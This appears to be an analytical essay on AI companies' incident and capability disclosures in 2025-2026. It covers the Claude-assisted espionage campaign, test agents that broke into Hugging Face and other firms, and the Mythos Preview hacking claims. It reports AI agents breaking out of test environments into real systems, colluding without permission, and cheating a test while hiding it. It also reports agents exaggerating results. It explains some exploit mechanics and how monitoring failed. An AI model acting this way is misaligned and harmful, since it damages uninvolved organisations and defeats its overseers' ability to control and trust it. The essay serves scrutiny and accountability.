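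The evidence of political use is much better. On June 5, 2025, two weeks after the model's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the test in a *New York Times* essay. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he urged lawmakers to require transparency from AI companies instead of freezing state regulation for ten years, as a bill backed by President Trump proposed. Anthropic was openly using its own finding to lobby soon after publishing it, for rules that would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors.

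The finding came up later that month at a House hearing on competition with China. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) argued on Anthropic's behalf that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI but also had to make it safe. *Congress Asks Better Questions* recounts that Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark about the blackmail. Clark answered that safety testing might reduce such risks, and Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better". The exchange shows that a legislator had noticed the test, but not that it changed any votes.

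Lawmakers reacted more forcefully when the harm was real. After Anthropic disclosed the first of the 2026 break-ins, they complained in a letter released by the Office of Representative Casar that the company had not handed over the relevant logs. They called for hearings and a full investigation into whether it had been negligent.

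## Two kinds of incident report, 2025 and 2026

An incident report is a published account of harm or misuse that happened outside a test. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a crime by outsiders, spies who had used Claude to break into other organizations. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each admitted to failures of their own, in which their models had broken into outside systems while the companies were testing them.

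### A spying campaign run largely by Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, warned affected organizations and contacted the authorities. In November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which blamed the activity on a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. China's foreign ministry said China does not support hacking.

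The attackers chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small tasks for Claude. They told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Claude then looked for ways in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack.

The report's best-known figure is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, which Anthropic based on the number, speed and pattern of the requests. The figure depends on what counts as work. In the full report, it is a share of the "tactical" work, which excludes strategic decisions such as choosing the targets. In a shorter post, Anthropic described it as a share of the whole campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Claude's share of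 the time was therefore between 86% and 99%, but the attack could not go ahead until the person approved it.

Anthropic also admitted that Claude had often exaggerated its results, a fact that an advertisement would probably have left out. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything.

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the shorter post, where it had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second. According to the full report, Claude actually made thousands of requests, often several per second. The mistake made the attack seem hundreds of times faster than it was.

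### What security researchers found missing

Reports on break-ins usually include indicators of compromise, traces of the attacker such as internet addresses or malicious files. Other organizations can look for them in their own systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* listed these indicators first among the details missing from Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint, according to CyberScoop. He added that the attackers' techniques were all available off the shelf and that outsiders could do little to validate the report.

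Others doubted the story itself. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted the researcher Daniel Card, who called the story "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, who did not believe attackers could get more out of AI models than everyone else could.

The report itself says that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. It argues that this makes the attack more worrying, because other groups could copy it without developing anything new.

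There is no comparable answer about the missing indicators. Anthropic said it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organizations. That may have helped those defenders, but no one else could search for the same intruders. The usual reason for leaving out details is also weaker here, because a list of one group's internet addresses mostly helps its potential victims, although the group could also learn from it what investigators know.

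### The charge about open models

After the report appeared, Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation of AI. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then at Meta, replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. David Sacks had also accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear.

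The report recommends stronger safeguards, more sharing of information about attacks and more use of AI in defense, for which it calls Claude's abilities "crucial". It does not ask for limits on open models, and is closer to advertising than to lobbying.

The case can support either side of the argument over open models. The spies used a closed model, so keeping it closed did not prevent the attack. But Anthropic could ban their accounts, and Dario Amodei has argued that open models are harder to keep safe because their developers lack this control. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. LeCun's employer, Meta, had the opposite interest because it had released open models.

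Events in 2026 made Anthropic's central claim more plausible. AI agents carried out long intrusions that no human directed, and one victim published its own evidence. But those agents ran on newer models, so the intrusions cannot confirm what happened in September 2025. Anthropic also kept publishing misuse reports, including one in September 2026 that covered dozens of groups, but its own reports are not independent confirmation.

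### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the 2026 incidents, models being tested for hacking ability left their test environments and entered real organizations' systems. The most serious known case involved Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets.

The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to disclose the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, a few days after the company detected the intrusion. The disclosure said that an autonomous AI system had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, but that there was no evidence of tampering with the public models on the site. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and reported the incident to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

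OpenAI did not know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

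OpenAI (2026) admitted its role the next day, July 21, in a post whose title said that the companies were partnering "to address security incident during model evaluation". OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion, but said that its own security team had discovered the activity internally, without saying when. According to Paganini (2026), Reuters reported less than a week later that OpenAI had failed to notice the activity for days. OpenAI's post was also partly an advertisement, since it contained a chart of models' hacking abilities and encouraged defenders to apply for access to OpenAI's models.

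OpenAI's account changed as more facts emerged. On July 28 the cloud company Modal Labs confirmed that the agents had also hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). That day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used accounts on four other services. It also said the "pre-release" model in its first post was a research prototype it had never intended to release. This mattered commercially because OpenAI was seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model.

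OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, was more critical of the company. It revealed that an internal team had seen some of the agents' unauthorized behavior in late May, and conceded that early signs should have led to a faster response. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from this attack, so the claim does not show that they would catch an unfamiliar attack.

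The admission delayed OpenAI's research and had legal consequences. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena that August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's August report. Three investigators had spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

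OpenAI said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Investigators later found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could hide their cheating.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. When the investigators noted gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. METR said it had noted any redactions important to its conclusions. It did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check the claims in it.

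METR was unusually frank about the pressure this created. It depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns had affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stood by its conclusions. The investigation was therefore a valuable check but not independent confirmation. Hugging Face's evidence was more independent, because the company collected it on its own systems before it knew OpenAI was involved.

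### Anthropic and Meta follow

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. These runs affected three organizations, the first in April. Anthropic identified all three cases by July 24, notified the organizations on July 27 and published its report on July 30. Neither of the two organizations it had managed to reach had noticed the break-ins. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of real data.

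Anthropic described the incidents in detail but presented them favorably. It called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure and listed several differences from OpenAI's incidents. It pointed out that its newest model had stopped after concluding that its target was real, while an older one had continued. But it warned that three uncontrolled incidents were too few to support firm conclusions about the models.

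On August 4, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Meta's incident became public through a press report, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* in The Information, which said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company. One unnamed source said that the model had changed the other company's internal systems. The News reported that Meta confirmed the break-in later that day and blamed a setup error by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Irregular had also worked on the tests in which Anthropic's incidents occurred. It said that Meta's case involved the "exact same" problem and no sophisticated hacking, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI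 model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*.

The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter to Meta that gives August 5 as the date of Meta's disclosure and includes questions about how Meta decides to relax a model's safeguards for a test. The affected company remained unnamed, and outsiders can't tell whether Meta would have disclosed the incident if it hadn't leaked.

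| Incident | First public account | Timing | Evidence from the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying with Claude | Anthropic, November 2025 | Two months after Anthropic noticed | Victims not named |
| OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face, July 16, 2026 | Days after the attack; OpenAI followed on July 21 | Detailed technical report |
| Claude in tests | Anthropic, July 30, 2026 | Over three months after the April case began to go unnoticed, six days after Anthropic found all three | Victims not named; two had not noticed |
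| Muse Spark in a test | The Information, August 2026 | Date of the break-in not given | Victim not named |

### How the press read the admissions

The headlines were more accurate than those about the blackmail test. The Associated Press headline, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), identified the source of the claim and said the hacking happened during testing. By the time of Meta's confirmation, Fortune (2026) was describing "a string of similar admissions". This may have made each later admission less damaging, since readers could see the problem as industry-wide.

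Some readers used the failures to rank the models. Willison (2026) called Anthropic's incidents "less impressive" than OpenAI's. An expert quoted by Scientific American said OpenAI's agent stood out for its persistence and its ability to combine several flaws, though it had not invented a wholly new way of hacking. A customer who wanted a capable security tool could read that as a recommendation.

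Scott, in *Meta pinned its model breakout on Irregular*, went further and argued that a safety disclosure "doubles as a product ad". The article also said that OpenAI had blamed Irregular, although OpenAI's agents had escaped from the company's own research systems. The disclosure plausibly worked as advertising, but the subpoena and the delays to OpenAI's research make that a poor explanation of why the company confessed. Sarah Shoker's argument that distant dangers distract from present harms also counts against this explanation. According to ABC News, she listed uncontrolled hacking incidents among the subjects that are uncomfortable for Silicon Valley.

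### What makes an incident report useful

Defenders first need to know whether the same attacker has reached them and what to do about it. In its first notice, Hugging Face described what the intruder had accessed, advised users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity, and said which weaknesses it had fixed, all without knowing who was behind the attack. Its fuller report on July 29 included code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI's August report was longer but less technical, according to Forlini. It contained no code and left out the instructions that researchers had given the agents.

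Hugging Face also advised other defenders to have an open model ready to run on their own computers. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model running on Hugging Face's own computers. Hugging Face had an interest in giving this advice, since its business depends on people sharing open models, but other defenders can test the advice by giving similar records to a commercial model.

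Preventing another incident requires different information, because investigators have to understand why the agent acted as it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools the agent used. These help investigators tell whether the incident was caused by a problem in the model's training, something misleading in its surroundings or a misunderstanding of its task. Fortune (2026) reported that after the attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release redacted records of its agents' activity.

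According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should establish which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether training had rewarded similar behavior. They would need to interview staff, run the models and search the training data. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, so a company could publish the basic facts first. Defenders need a list of indicators sooner than that.

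### Which kind is easier to check

Misuse reports are hard to check because the developer and the victim each hold only part of the evidence. The developer can see what its customers asked the model to do, but a victim who detects an intruder may not know which model the intruder used. To confirm Anthropic's 2025 account, someone would have to match its records with those of the organizations the spies attacked, which Anthropic did not name.

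A company's admission that its own agents caused harm is initially more believable than a misuse report, since the company has little reason to invent a break-in that could bring lawsuits. But it still has reasons to minimize the damage, blame a contractor or describe the failure as easy to fix. Outsiders could check OpenAI's account much better than Anthropic's or Meta's because Hugging Face had noticed the attack, kept records and was willing to publish them. A misuse report would be just as easy to check if the victim were equally forthcoming.

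### Which kind is more likely to go unreported

Companies can miss both misuse by outsiders and harm caused by their own agents. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and often nobody is watching when criminals run an open model on their own machines. A company that discovers misuse can present itself as the defender that caught the spies. When its own agents cause the harm, publishing a report invites investigations and shows that its controls failed. Unless the law requires a report, a company has more reason to stay quiet about its own failures, especially if the victim has not noticed.

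The order of events in 2026 supports this concern. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew what its agents had done. OpenAI's admission then prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which had contained incidents since April. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, Anthropic might not have found its own cases until much later.

Companies also know of many incidents they have not announced individually. The Decoder reports that METR used private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had tried to hide what they had done.

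*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites aviation and health care, where formal reporting systems collect near misses as well as accidents. In late May, an OpenAI team saw behavior that was this kind of early warning. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand its significance, and the attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

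## Claude Mythos Preview and the tests of its hacking ability, 2026

In April 2026, before any of that year's break-ins during testing became public, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it would not make the model generally available. Many of the reported flaws were in programs that other people maintain, so outsiders could check some of the claims without Anthropic's permission. Over the following months, a government institute, several security companies and the maintainers of well-known programs did so.

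### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic published the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), on April 7. The company wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had found nearly all of them without human guidance.

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model through a program called Project Glasswing. The launch partners were three big cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), two chipmakers (Nvidia and Broadcom), two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), Apple, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source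 security groups. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model and eventually to release models like Mythos Preview widely.

The table paraphrases six statements from the announcement and marks the purpose each one served. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write.

| Anthropic's statement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| These abilities will soon spread, perhaps to people who will not deploy them safely, and the damage could be severe | Warning |
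| AI models can beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws | Warning and sales |
| Mythos Preview has the highest scores of any model so far on a variety of coding tests | Sales |
| Once the credits run out, participants can pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens | Sales |
| The United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI | Policy |
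| Governments have an essential role in assessing and reducing the risks, and Anthropic is ready to help them | Policy |

The comparison with human experts is both a warning and an advertisement, like the invented announcement about banking software. The coding scores were somewhat relevant to the warning, because Anthropic attributed the model's hacking skill to its general skill with code. But they also advertised the model to software companies as the best at programming.

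Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, but it did not ask for any particular law. It suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such large security projects. Two months later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to two newer models.

### The evidence Anthropic published

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), published the same day, explained how Anthropic's researchers looked for flaws. They put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code, run the program and test its guesses. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then examined different files, starting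 with the highest-rated, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

Their most striking example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver tells the sender which ranges of bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each range was plausible but didn't check the start, so an attacker could send a start value about two billion (2^31) bytes away from any real position.

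Such a value broke OpenBSD's method of comparing positions. OpenBSD subtracted one position from another and checked the sign of the result, but it stored that result in a format whose largest value is 2^31 − 1, so a difference of 2^31 wrapped around and became negative. Suppose the only gap starts at byte 100 and the highest acknowledged byte is 110. The attacker sends a start value of 100 + 2^31. Subtracting 100 gives 2^31, which wraps around to a negative number, so the value seems to come before byte 100. Subtracting 110 gives 2^31 − 10, which still fits, so the value also seems to come after byte 110. OpenBSD then deletes the only gap in its list, tries to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crashes.

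A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

Another example was less serious than the announcement implied. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic presented the flaw as one of thousands of zero-days, "many of them critical", but Carlini and colleagues wrote that it was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

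The researchers reported a larger advance in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser's engine for JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already patched these flaws, and the exploits worked in a JavaScript shell, which runs the language without the rest of the browser. The 181 successes are therefore good evidence of skill, but they were not 181 ways to take over a Firefox user's computer.

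Mythos Preview also wrote an exploit for FreeBSD, another operating system, that let an attacker take complete control of a machine over the network without a password. Carlini and colleagues added that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find flaws that allow this kind of attack overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

Outsiders could examine very little of this at first. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published hashes of some reports. It promised to publish those reports within 135 days of notifying the software's maker. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the secrecy made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial substitute for outside checks, they reported that security contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and given exactly the same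 severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

### The charge of marketing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". OpenAI had already announced that it would restrict a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber because of its hacking ability.

Bruce Schneier, the security expert who had defended full disclosure in 2001, made a similar charge. Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. He suspected OpenAI of wanting some of the attention for itself. But he accepted in the same post that the new models could write working exploits without human help, and that the people panicking about this were right about the problem, though not necessarily about its timing.

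Four days later, Schneier and David Lie made a more detailed complaint in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). They wrote that Anthropic had shown the public "a highlight reel" and left out how often the model mistook sound code for vulnerable code. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people must sort through them, which makes it less useful to defenders and less dangerous in the hands of amateurs. The 89% agreement on severity did not show how often the model raised false alarms.

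Schneier and Lie also worried about programs unlike the code the model had trained on, such as those in medical devices and industrial control systems. They expected Mythos Preview to find fewer flaws there by itself, but thought an attacker who knew the field could use it to find many more. About 50 selected organizations could not supply all the expertise needed to defend such systems. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for researchers, and they objected that a private company was deciding whose systems to defend first. Even so, they considered the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness".

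### The British government's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

AISI also used "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the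 equipment. By late May it had completed both simulations, according to Anthropic's first progress report on Project Glasswing.

These simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI had also given it network access and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

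AISI does not sell AI models, so its result is more credible than Anthropic's. However, because the institute relies on developers for access to unreleased models, its result is not quite independent confirmation. The test also measured a different ability from the one Anthropic mainly claimed. Breaking into a network built for an exercise requires different skills from finding an unknown flaw in a program that experts have examined for decades.

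### Firefox's repairs and Anthropic's figures for May

Better evidence about unknown flaws came from the people who had to fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 22, 2026) reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla had little reason to spend time repairing imaginary flaws or to exaggerate how many its browser contained. The comparison between the two models is weaker evidence, because Mozilla may have searched harder or differently the second time.

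Anthropic said its roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and judged that the model had a lower false-alarm rate than human testers. These were the partners' own counts, and readers could not examine most of the flaws.

The company gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, including 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) of high or critical severity.

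This partly answered Schneier and Lie. About one in ten of the assessed reports was a false alarm, which is low for this kind of work. But the model had already checked its own findings before the count, so the figure does not show how many false alarms it initially raised. The security company Tenable spent over 500 hours testing the model as part of Project Glasswing. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the model's raw output as noisy and expensive to check, and reports that the number and severity of findings varied by up to 30% between runs.

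The May figures also suggest that Mythos Preview overstated severity more often than the April sample had indicated. Reviewers lowered the ratings of 493 (31%) of the 1,587 real flaws that the model had rated high or critical. In the April sample of 198, reviewers agreed with 89% of the model's ratings, so they lowered at most 11%. That sample was much smaller and may have contained unusually clear cases.

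From the May results, Anthropic estimated that its open-source search had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. It applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 reports, which assumes that the unassessed reports were about as accurate as the assessed ones. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* pointed out that outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of the 23,019 possible flaws of every severity. Anthropic had sent some of the other 21,119 straight to maintainers who asked for them.

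By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the estimated 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Most of the reports were recent, but Anthropic also said that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. A model that could find still more flaws was therefore less valuable to defenders than the headline numbers implied, at least until they had more people or better tools to make repairs.

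### Whether cheaper models could find the same flaws

Keeping Mythos Preview private would protect nobody if publicly available models were just as capable. The best-known attempt to show that they were came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. Its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, published the results soon after Anthropic's announcement.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported giving eight small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained two of Anthropic's best examples. All eight recognized the FreeBSD flaw, a buffer overflow, in which a program copies more data into a block of memory than fits there. The smallest model used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, less than a two-hundredth of Mythos Preview's input price. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one model worked out the whole chain of errors,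 and another declared the code robust.

Fort had removed the hardest part of the search. FreeBSD contains a huge amount of code, but he gave his models the one function that mattered, explained what it did, and told them to look for security problems. A program that called every piece of code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight.

Chase Brower, a reader, pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw when he gave it the repaired code. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one model was right every time. Repaired code closely resembles the vulnerable original, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code would probably be lower. But even a much lower rate would give a maintainer who scanned thousands of functions too many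 false alarms to check.

Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, ran a harder version of the test for *Needles and haystacks* (2026). The company gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and the leading models from OpenAI and Google, the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, with eight attempts per model. No model fully explained the OpenBSD flaw in any of the 40 runs. On the FreeBSD file, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, identifying the right function and part of the mechanism in two of its eight runs.

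The models did better when Semgrep gave them only the relevant function. The three leading commercial models then recognized the FreeBSD flaw in every run, but Opus 4.6 fully explained the OpenBSD flaw in only one of eight runs. Semgrep concluded that none of the models found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints", and for FreeBSD the function's name was a sufficient hint.

Semgrep's test was also limited. Semgrep did not run Mythos Preview under the same conditions, and it gave each model eight attempts per file, while Anthropic had made about a thousand runs across OpenBSD. Those runs covered many files, so it is unclear how many attempts Mythos Preview needed on the relevant file. An older model might also have succeeded with enough attempts.

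The two companies' results are compatible. Cheap models could often recognize a flaw once someone had found the right place to look, but finding that place was harder. A good system of automated tools can do some of that searching, as Fort argued and Semgrep found. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, which used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, similarly found that public models already had the main abilities needed but remained difficult to use reliably.

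Schneier went further than this evidence when he wrote that AISLE had used older, cheaper models to replicate the vulnerabilities that Anthropic found. Fort said his experiments did not show that open models could independently find the FreeBSD flaw and turn it into an attack.

The gap between cheap models and Mythos Preview was smallest in recognizing flaws and largest in exploiting them. The full FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw gave an attacker only about 304 bytes, so Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 requests. When Fort described the problem to the other models, several suggested plausible workarounds, which he did not test, but none suggested using several requests. He concluded that this was where Mythos Preview stood apart. Semgrep's *Mythos* also described writing exploits as the model's biggest advance.

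According to Anthropic's May update, Mythos Preview also came first on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of how well AI models write exploits. Anthropic had supported the development of both, so they are less independent than they may appear.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* compared how well 17 setups found a common website weakness that lets one user open another user's records, for instance by changing a number in a web address. The setup with Mythos Preview ranked 15th for the share of known flaws it found. The ranking is rough because Semgrep graded the Mythos results by a different method and ran the model inside an Anthropic product set to look for many kinds of flaws at once. Still, it is a reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was the best choice for every security task.

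### What the model found in curl

The result that skeptics cited most came from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation but never received it. Someone else who had access scanned curl with the model and sent him a report on May 6.

Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) described a Mythos report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of curl's code. After several hours of work, curl's security team decided that three were false alarms, because curl's documentation already described the behavior, and that another was an ordinary bug. The fifth was a real vulnerability of low severity. The report also listed about 20 bugs that posed no security risk, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

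Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for perhaps a dozen vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that those tools had found the easier flaws first and that Mythos Preview might do better on other software. He also thought that all modern AI models had become good at finding flaws, and that projects that ignored them were leaving flaws for attackers to find.

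Curl is one of the most thoroughly examined programs in the world, and many people gave this as the explanation for the result. It can't be the whole explanation, because curl still contained flaws that the Mythos scan had not reported. In June the project fixed 18 vulnerabilities in a single release, including one that was 25 years old, according to Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*. AISLE had found six of them. However, many people and tools had searched for those 18, while Mythos Preview had made one initial scan.

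The number of security reports affected curl more than any one model did. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg wrote in late May that the project was receiving more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate, and that their quality was higher than ever. He was spending almost all his time on them, and his wife had become concerned about his working hours.

In November curl received a much larger set of findings from OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service that examines important open-source projects. The service reported 45 vulnerabilities, rating 44 low severity and one medium. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

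These results may not be about Mythos Preview, because Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the service uses. The curl team had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, while only five identified a security flaw. Reviewers had found a milder version of this pattern in May, when most of the reports were real but many were less serious than the model had rated them.

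### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic lost sales to the general public by withholding the model, but organizations in the program could pay for access after using their credits, at what Fort described as several times the price of Opus 4.6. The $100 million in credits amounted to a generous free trial for a large software company. They cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because Anthropic set the price at which it valued them.

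Three of the launch partners that gave endorsements, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also had a stake in the model's success because they offered it to program participants through their cloud services.

Anthropic also used the program to promote other products. In its May update, the company recommended Claude Security, a new tool that uses its publicly available models to scan and repair customers' code, and said users had patched more than 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks. It recommended the tool again on June 2 in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced access to Mythos Preview for about 150 more organizations. This is direct evidence that Anthropic presented the danger together with a product for dealing with it, but it does not show how many customers bought the tool because of the warning. A rise in Anthropic's sales or valuation that spring would not show this either,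 because the company was also releasing other models.

Anthropic may also have limited access because it was short of computing power. A model this expensive presumably needs a great deal of computing power, and serving 50 organizations takes much less than serving the public. In its announcement, Anthropic gave only the lack of adequate safeguards as a reason, and no public document shows that a shortage influenced the decision.

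### What the critics stood to gain

Altman ran Anthropic's main rival, so he benefited if customers thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The charge may still be fair, but his word adds little to the evidence for it.

AISLE's interest was even more direct. Fort mainly argued that the value lay in the system built around a model, not in the model itself, and AISLE sells such a system. The Next Web later reported that the company was marketing a product called Snapshot to organizations that could not get access to Mythos. Fort had previously worked at Anthropic, and AISLE's investors included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to AISLE (2025). Fort disclosed that he was AISLE's founder in a forum comment disputing that Mythos was much better than other models at finding zero-days. He also published the full transcripts of his April experiments, so readers could check what the models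 had written.

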